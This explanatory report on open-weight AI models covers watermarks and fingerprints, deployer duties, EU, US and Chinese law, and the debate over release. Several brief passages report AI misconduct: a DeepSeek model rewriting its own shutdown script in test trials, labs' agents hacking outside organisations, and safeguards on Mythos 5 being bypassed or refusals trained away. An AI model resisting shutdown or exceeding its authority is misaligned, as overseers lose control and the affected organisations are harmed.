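Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number from the favoured halves. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is about 4.2, and a score that high would occur by chance in roughly one in 90,000 texts. If 13 of 20 are favoured, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3, which would occur by chance in about one in 11. A watermark can therefore identify a long report much more reliably than a short scam message. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark.

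The provider of a closed service controls how tokens are chosen, so it can watermark all of the model's output. Once a model is downloaded, whoever runs it controls that step and can leave the watermark out. A developer can try to train the watermark into the weights, but further training can weaken it, much as it weakens refusals.

Fingerprints are harder to remove by accident, because compression and light fine-tuning leave most of a model's structure and behaviour in place. Investigators can therefore often tell that two models are related by comparing them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) applies this idea to models with incomplete records. This could help identify a model's parent when the uploader hasn't named it, which is the problem Xu and colleagues found.

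Responsibility is harder to trace when someone trains a new model on an old one's answers, a process called distillation. The new model has its own weights, which may look nothing like the original's. In *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2025) withdrew a draft licence meant to cover such models, partly because there was no reliable way to verify distillation. Duan (2026) later revived the draft with a rule that distilled models must carry a notice, which depends on people admitting that they used distillation.

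A fingerprint also can't identify the person responsible. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same file, so proving that a scammer used GLM-5.3 only narrows the suspects to people with a copy. Fingerprints are more useful in disputes like Cursor's, where the company behind the product is known and the question is which model it contains.

### What should a deployer settle before launch?

A hospital that wants an assistant to read scanned letters, listen to dictated notes and update appointments can buy a closed service, whose provider does much of the safety work under the contract. If the hospital downloads an open multimodal model instead, it has to do that work itself or pay someone else to do it.

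| Decision | With an open-weight model | With a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | Check the licence of the exact copy and of the models it came from | Accept the provider's contract and usage rules |
| The model | Choose a trusted source and keep a record of the version | The provider supplies it and may change it |
| Refusals | Test them with text, images and speech, and again after fine-tuning or compression | The provider trains and tests them; the hospital tests its own product |
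| Screening | Choose guard models that cover every kind of input | The provider's filters are already running |
| Tools | Set permissions and isolation | Mostly the hospital's job here too |
| Misuse | Keep logs, review them and decide who can suspend a user | The provider watches for serious misuse; the hospital still manages its staff |
| Updates | Follow news of flaws, then test and install new versions | The provider installs them |
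| Emergencies | Decide who can switch the system off and what staff will use instead | The provider can also cut off access, with or without the hospital's agreement |

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, puts the licence first, and a multimodal model's licence can rule out a project. IntuitionLabs' *Open Weight AI Model Licenses* explains that Meta's policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence for its multimodal models from companies based in the EU, though they may use a product that someone else has built with them. A hospital in Lyon, for example, could buy such a product but couldn't build its own. If the hospital fine-tunes a model, it also becomes a modifier, which can bring additional legal duties.

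The hospital should check the model file as well as the paperwork. Hugging Face scans models for malicious code and shows the results before download, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. The scan helps protect the hospital's computers, but it doesn't test whether the model gives safe answers. The hospital needs to test that with its own examples, such as a blurred prescription, a dictated note with a relative talking in the background, or a letter with a planted instruction.

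Each job in the table needs a named person, and those that continue after launch are the easiest to neglect. A hospital may test a model carefully in January but have nobody watching for newly discovered flaws by June. If it can't staff this work, a closed service or a managed product is probably safer, even if the open model did better in testing.

If the hospital rents the open model from an inference provider instead, it should get the details in writing. These include which version the provider runs, whether it has compressed the weights, which guard models are on, how long it keeps recordings, and how much notice it will give before changing any of these.

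## What does the law require?

Developers and deployers take many safety measures voluntarily, but some are becoming legal requirements. The EU has general rules for large models, some US states have rules for the very largest, and China relies mostly on guidance. None of the three bans open weights outright.

### Which duties does the EU lift for open models?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

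The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open models from some of these duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model that qualifies | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
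| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the assumption that a model with public weights is already transparent. The Commission keeps the copyright and training-data duties because weights reveal little about the data or how the developer respected copyright. That reasoning is sound, but the required training-data summary can contain very little detail, as with Inkling's, which names one dataset.

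The exemption also disadvantages deployers, because a hospital's software supplier, for example, has a legal right to documentation for an ordinary closed model but not for an exempt open one.

### What counts as an open licence?

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, including its limitations. The developer can verify users for safety reasons if this doesn't unfairly discriminate against them, for example by country of origin.

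A licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users or for particular commercial uses. Optional paid services are acceptable, so Thinking Machines doesn't lose the exemption just by selling Tinker. The Commission also accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, as long as they don't unfairly single out particular users.

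Inkling's Apache 2.0 licence and GLM-5.3 Flash's MIT licence should both pass this test. Kimi K3's licence probably fails, because businesses that sell inference need a separate agreement. GLM-5.3's licence is harder to classify. Z.ai could call its security review a safety term, but that argument looks weak because the review depends on a company's revenue rather than on how it uses the model.

### Why does the exemption end at systemic risk?

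The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its ability to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through all the products built on a model. An open licence makes this spread easier. The Commission says that an open licence does not by itself exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from any of the duties.

A model falls into this category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer.

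The threshold measures the size of the training run rather than how dangerous the resulting model is. A dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Distillation complicates the count because the developer doesn't have to include the compute used to train the original model.

### Is Inkling above the threshold?

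The guidelines give a common approximation for training computation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula is meant for dense models. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, so the smaller number gives a better estimate of the arithmetic performed:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

This estimate is about 11% above the threshold. It is based on published figures, not a number from Thinking Machines, and could easily be wrong by more than 11%. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, which here would give a range of about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25.

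The true total is probably higher than the estimate because the formula covers only pretraining. Developers must also count later training, such as Inkling's reinforcement learning, and the computation used to generate any synthetic data that isn't public. Using all 975 billion parameters in the formula would give 2.6 × 10^26, but this figure would include arithmetic that never took place.

If Inkling is above the threshold, its open licence no longer exempts Thinking Machines from anything in the table. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model had reached or would reach the threshold, which could be before training finished. It could reasonably argue that Inkling is not among the most advanced models, since it would be only just over the threshold and stronger models existed when it came out. But the company would have to supply the evidence,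 and the duties would apply while the Commission decided.

The Commission also doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the category. The company's main argument for release, that Inkling added no material risk beyond existing open models, wouldn't help either, because the law compares a model's abilities with those of the most advanced models, open or closed.

That comparison also changes over time, because the Commission says "most advanced" doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability. A model that would have counted as high-risk one year may not the next, even if it is just as dangerous. Developers' marginal-risk tests have the same weakness.

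### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who modifies a model can take on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects its generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether:

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original

For Inkling, a third is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to further training on 15 trillion tokens. A hospital that fine-tunes Inkling on its own letters will use far less. If the original model was classed as having systemic risk, a company that exceeded the threshold would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission. Its documentation, copyright and training-data duties would cover only its own changes.

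The rule works less well for harmful changes. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, researchers retrained models on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. Training Inkling on the same number of tokens would reach about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Removing refusals can take even less training. The Commission could still treat someone who makes such changes as a provider, because its underlying test mentions systemic risk, but its numerical rule weighs against doing so.

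The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. If so, a developer of an open model with systemic risk has a legal as well as a practical reason to test the effects of fine-tuning.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The second threshold can be very strict, since a dense model with 30 billion parameters would reach it after about 185 billion tokens of extra training, even if the original was trained on many trillions. A modifier can therefore take on duties it would have avoided if the original developer had disclosed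 how much computation it used.

Different rules apply when developers modify their own models. The Commission treats all of a provider's later training on the same pretrained base as part of one model's lifecycle. GLM-5.3 would therefore count as the same model as GLM-5.2, despite its much stronger cyber abilities. If the model has systemic risk, Z.ai must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle.

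### What changed in the EU in 2026?

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but the official text of Article 53, updated to 27 July, shows no change to the open-source exemption. The main changes affect finished AI systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products in August 2028. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

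Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now demand information, test models, require changes, order a model's recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

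According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. (Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it benefits when they take the rules seriously.) Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients and notes that the Commission hasn't published the full list, so outsiders can't tell how many of them publish open models.

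Some of the letters concern duties that still apply to open developers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes a second set of letters about copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks or hadn't published training-data summaries.

The most public cases involve closed developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Commission wrote to both companies after their agents hacked outside organisations, because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, as 虎嗅网 explains. An open release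 avoids that uncertainty, because publishing the weights for download in the EU normally puts the model on the market.

In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the only publicly known actions are letters and warnings. A shortage of staff may be part of the reason, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement started (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

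### The United States

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. In a report that July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government not restrict the publication of weights for the time being, but monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. It wrote the report under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. *Beyond the Binary* found that in mid-2025 there were no enforceable federal rules for open-weight models and that White House support for American leadership in them was growing.

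As of December 2026, the federal position is still closer to NTIA's advice than to a licensing system. CAISI tests open models and publishes the results, but a developer's permission to release a model doesn't depend on them. The government has intervened more forcefully with closed models, as in its June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The states have gone further. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law has no exemption for open weights. It counts a model as deployed when the developer gives it to others to use, copy or modify, including by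 download.

However, few open developers may reach the threshold. Inkling's estimated training compute is about a ninth of it. Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters per token, would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach it. Later training also counts, as 虎嗅网 notes, and could push some models over the limit. But a threshold meant to identify the most dangerous models may miss efficient ones that are nearly as capable.

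New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It applies to large frontier developers and doesn't exempt open weights either. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a law, which 虎嗅网 says covers the development of models as well as their release.

### China

China's most detailed statement on the subject is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the previous version, from 2025, was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. That version warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that open models could help criminals train malicious ones.

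Version 3.0 says that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update every copy. It criticises closed models because one company designs the safeguards, outsiders struggle to check them, and users can't adjust them.

Tse and colleagues report that, for open releases, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to work together on rules for disclosing risks, state clearly which uses they prohibit, and settle who is responsible for security. These measures would mostly provide better information, and they don't give developers any new way to stop someone who ignores the rules.

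The framework isn't binding. In a broadcast interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) calls it guidance, but says regulators can use it as a standard. Chinese companies may therefore feel pressure to follow it even though it is voluntary. China has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023. According to *Beyond the Binary*, they cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights rather than testing for dangerous abilities.

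The clearest limit on publishing weights is a company policy, which DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 and can change at any time. Under the policy, a model approved for DeepSeek's hosted service needs a separate approval before the company releases its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones.

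In a test published about a week earlier, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails, but in 12% with filters on. A separate decision therefore makes sense, because approval based only on the hosted version would have missed much of the problem.

### Which duties assume control?

A developer can provide documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary if it knows how it built the model, but it must still control the model to meet other duties. According to Tse and colleagues, many of the protocols in an earlier Chinese framework for frontier models also depend on the developer being able to limit access, monitor use or reverse a release.

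| Duty or power | Closed developer | Open developer after release |
|---|---|---|
| Track and report serious incidents | Can search its own records | Depends on news, researchers and deployers |
| Keep reducing systemic risk | Can change the live model and its filters | Can publish a new version and warn users |
| Protect the weights from theft | Useful for as long as they stay private | Useful only before publication |
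| Withdraw or recall the model | Can switch it off | Can take down its own page, but not existing copies |

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so they don't have to report incidents they never discover. Official incident counts would therefore overrepresent closed models, as the public record of misuse does.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly recognises this. *Beyond the Binary* says the code accepts that open models are hard to monitor and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This adaptation is sensible, but it relies more on tests that developers run before anyone outside has used the model.

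The Act now also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. A hospital supplier that builds a product on an open model can comply, but someone who runs the model privately can leave out the mark, as they can with a watermark.

### What if the developer is in another country?

The EU's rules apply wherever a provider is based. If a company in Beijing uploads a model to Hugging Face and people in the EU can download it, the company, not Hugging Face, is the provider. But if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the company doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the Commission may have nobody there to contact. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk does need a representative.

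A developer can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out use of its model in the EU, including in products sold there. Anyone who then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. The same applies to putting a system into service, so a hospital in Lyon that built its own assistant on an excluded model could be responsible for a model it knows little about. Meta's licence for Llama 4 probably doesn't shift responsibility in this way, because it lets European companies use products that others have built with the model.

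Enforcing the rules abroad is harder than extending them there. A fine is a serious threat to a company with customers or assets in the EU, but much less so to a small developer with neither. The Commission could restrict access to the developer's model in the EU, and large hosts and businesses would probably comply, but existing copies would remain.

American states face the same difficulty with Chinese developers, whose models are already popular. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were Chinese and open-weight. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. National law can still limit what a local hospital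 deploys and require disclosures from a local developer, but it can do little to control model files that someone abroad has already published.

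## Should the most capable weights be released?

In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese labs accused of copying American models through distillation.

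NVIDIA responded by organising an open letter against restrictions. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not sign.

### Positions and interests

Few of the people involved are simply for or against open models. Amodei is the best-known critic of the letter, but in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards, says in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable* that it is hard to overstate the benefits of these models, but he spends most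 of the talk on their risks. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and signed the letter, but days before it signed, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described it as warning policymakers about powerful open models.

Most of the companies involved stand to gain from the policy they support. NVIDIA sells the processors that run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Many other signatories host open models or build products on them. Lambert, who supports openness mainly for the sake of science, says big companies also have a less noble motive for supporting it. They like to "commoditize their complements", meaning they want whatever people use alongside their product to be cheap, as free models are for a company that sells chips.

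Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they benefit when governments worry about open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei replies that protecting American companies from competition has never been the goal. Masnick (2026) is unconvinced, writing in a headline that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes open models good. Two of Amodei's three measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but the third would also apply to Anthropic.

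### The case for release

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review). If a handful of companies control the strongest models, they decide who can use them, for what and at what price. Lambert asks how anyone could trust one group to govern the technology safely. This argument, more than any other, requires releasing the most capable models, because a few companies would still control the best model even if everyone had the second-best.

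The best reply is that publishing weights doesn't spread the ability to make the next model. Training one still takes enormous computing power, and the few developers that have it can stop publishing whenever they like. Amodei adds that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret, which open releases would do nothing to prevent. Both points seem right, but they don't fully answer Seger, because a published model gives everyone a minimum level of ability that no company can later take away, even if it doesn't make them equal to the company that trained it.

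Independent research is another reason for release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Much research doesn't need the strongest model, and closed developers could let researchers examine their models without releasing the weights. But Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, tells Hall that providers offer special access mainly for defensive security, and that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Providers that choose who gets access can also turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass them.

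NVIDIA and its partners argue that defenders need powerful models they can run and adapt themselves. As evidence, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites a break-in at Hugging Face, during which the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as the main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing, making and distributing a vaccine could take years. Software is more favourable to defenders, because they can send a fix to millions of computers at once. The Hugging Face case is also weaker evidence for releasing the *most* capable models than it first appears, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being well behind the best closed models at the time. Hugging Face mainly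 needed a competent model without someone else's filters.

Open models also reduce dependence on a single provider or country, because nobody can cut off a downloaded copy the way they can cut off access to a closed model. In June 2026, a US order cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 days after their release. The order followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got round Mythos 5's safeguards, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Burnham (2026), a China analyst at a Washington think tank, argues that such sudden changes in access have pushed more American companies towards Chinese models.

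Many governments already build on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the US and China, covers 50 language-model projects. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so 58% use open weights for at least part of their work. Without open weights, a country that can't afford to train a large model may have to rent one from abroad.

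The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder, since a country can keep the copy it has, but the country would still rely on a foreign developer for the next version and couldn't check what went into the training data.

### The case against release

Amodei and Casper both stress that nobody can take back published weights. The signatories of NVIDIA's letter accept this, but reply that outsiders can also breach or misuse closed models. That is true, and nobody could take back stolen weights either. However, theft might not give the public access to the weights, as release does, and CNAS (2024) notes that closed developers are spending heavily to prevent theft.

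A better reply is that a mistaken release can become less harmful with time. As people repair old software, a model that can attack only that software becomes less dangerous. This argument is weaker for biology. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus might be almost as useful to them five years later, unless countries had built up their defences by then.

Developers also can't monitor what people do with downloaded models. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which has found that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices. The letter's signatories would rather tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" than assume that closed systems are safer, but *Beyond the Binary* argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Waiting is reasonable for harms like fraud,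 where early cases are usually small enough to learn from, but it is a poor approach to engineered pandemics because the first demonstrated harm could be catastrophic.

The third objection is that one person can remove a model's safeguards for everyone. Casper points to the thousands of altered models already on Hugging Face. A safeguard that 99% of users couldn't remove would offer little protection once someone in the other 1% had shared an altered copy. Users of closed models share jailbreaks too, but the provider can block the ones it finds.

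A developer can try to reduce the risk of releasing weights by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz titles one section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Amodei, by contrast, calls the modular training that Anthropic and AE Studio have studied promising, and says tests should settle whether the risks of open models can be reduced. Mowshowitz's heading seems about right for cyber abilities today, since nobody knows how to remove them without making a model worse at programming. For biology it is too pessimistic, because filtering training data has worked fairly well in small models.

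### Is restraint by one developer pointless?

Ion Stoica doubts the value of restricting American developers and asks Hall, "What's the alternative?" An essay in Just Security similarly argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people worldwide are adapting and improving open models.

Buying time can still be worthwhile. If another developer will eventually publish something similar, the benefit of holding a model back is roughly:

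harm avoided ≈ months until a comparable release × extra harm per month

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is at least as strong by most accounts, in early November. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, the release of weights this capable would therefore have been delayed by about ten weeks, compared with the two weeks Z.ai actually waited. The delay could have been longer if competition from GLM-5.3 led Moonshot AI to publish sooner.

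A ten-week delay helps only if people use it to prepare. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said companies may have to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A software company can fix many flaws in ten weeks, but a country can do much less to prepare for a pandemic in that time. A short delay is therefore more useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, where the worst case is far more serious.

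The claim that restraint is pointless also assumes that other developers' plans are fixed. Each company may say it has to publish because the others will, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. China's plans aren't settled either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July speech called both for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

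In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US compete rather than hold back, making safer open models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. This could give ordinary deployers a safer model to choose, but it would do little about attackers, who can keep using the less safe one.

### What if closed developers slowed down?

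On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a version that would apply only in the US.

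If only closed developers slowed down, open models could catch up. Measuring both speeds as a share of today's pace, the time this would take is:

months to catch up = current lag ÷ (open speed − closed speed)

If open models trail closed ones by five months and only closed development slows to half speed, open models would catch up in 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10 months. Defenders would then no longer see new abilities before they became free to download. Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open models, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that a lead of about six months limits the danger of an open model seizing control, provided the closed models ahead of it are aligned, meaning they reliably do what people intend. Slowing only closed development would erode that protection too.

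But open developers might also slow down, because some of them learn from closed models. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If both groups dropped to half speed, the difference in ability would stay the same, but open models would need ten months to make it up instead of five. A slowdown by closed developers could therefore double the time defenders have if open developers slow down too, or eventually remove it if they don't.

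Nobody knows how much open progress depends on closed progress. If closed developers slowed to half their present speed and open ones to three-quarters, the open ones would catch up in 20 months. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer an international slowdown to an American one. It also helps explain why Amodei wants limits on chips and distillation, which would slow developers that American law can't reach.

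### Proposals between full release and secrecy

Several proposals would keep some of the benefits of openness without publishing the strongest weights immediately:

| Proposal | What it preserves | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Full openness for models that pass, and limited access to others | Misuse after the last tier; release by developers that skip the tiers |
| Fixed delay behind closed models | Eventual access for everyone, and time for repairs | Threats that take years to prepare for; earlier releases elsewhere |
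| Access for vetted users | Use by approved defenders and researchers | Dependence on the provider; wrongful refusals |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customisation, with monitoring | Dependence on the provider; exposure of private data |
| Public funding of defence | Openness, and protection whoever publishes | Attacks for which no good defence exists |

Tiered release is the most flexible. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a version in which developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. But no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Casper describes a technical variant called split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the rest behind an API. The developer could still cut off access, but researchers have yet to make the method secure, efficient and competitive.

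A fixed delay after the release of a comparable closed model would be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which model counts as comparable, and different tests give different answers. Open models already trail closed ones by about five months on cyber tests, so a six-month minimum would add only about a month. A 12-month rule would have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private until June 2027, a year after Anthropic released the comparable Mythos 5. Such a rule would also protect closed developers from competition from free models for a year, so their advice on its length would warrant some scepticism.

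Vetted access and hosted fine-tuning have the advantage of giving the provider the most control, and they would satisfy many businesses and some researchers. That control is also a weakness, because the provider or its government can still end the arrangement, so neither option answers the argument about concentration of power.

Funding defence doesn't depend on any developer's restraint. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July 2026, is a private effort of this kind. Its members include Microsoft, Hugging Face, Thinking Machines Lab and the Linux Foundation. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent at the launch. The members are sharing software for checking agents' identities, isolating agents and finding flaws in code. NVIDIA contributed NOOA, a research framework meant to make agents easier to test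 and audit.

The alliance also wants governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and to invest in shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools. The first request is too simple, since the same model can be both an asset and a liability. The second is more convincing, and mostly doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the most capable weights. For example, a hospital can use open tools to isolate an agent even if the agent runs on a closed model.

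The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities reaches a similar conclusion about defence from a less partisan starting point. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. For open models, they prioritise testing what a model can do after harmful retraining, filtering training data, removing dangerous abilities and tracing altered copies. They consider data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove after release. They also recommend faster repair of software flaws and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none.

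The contributors set research priorities rather than policy, so they didn't have to agree on which weights developers should publish. They still describe managing the misuse of open models as a shared international interest, which is notable because the group includes both American and Chinese developers.

### Government proposals in late 2026

The US government has not settled on a policy. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that American open-weight models were exempt from the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. If so, the review omits these models even though their release cannot be reversed.

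Outside government, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed in October a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Any licensing system could face a court challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends building in speech protections regardless.

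China made a more concrete proposal on 16 October, publishing draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a model containing restricted technology is deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use it through an API, website or app. China would therefore be stricter about handing over a model than about letting foreigners use it on a Chinese company's servers, where the company can still monitor them.

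The draft would leave large gaps in any limit on open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect existing copies of GLM-5.3, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. A general-purpose model can also find flaws and write malicious code without being built to do either. The draft's effect on new models will depend on whether officials treat those abilities as restricted technology and whether they count uploading weights to a foreign site as an export. The ministry took comments until 15 November and required companies to register certain transfers in the meantime. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights during the comment period.
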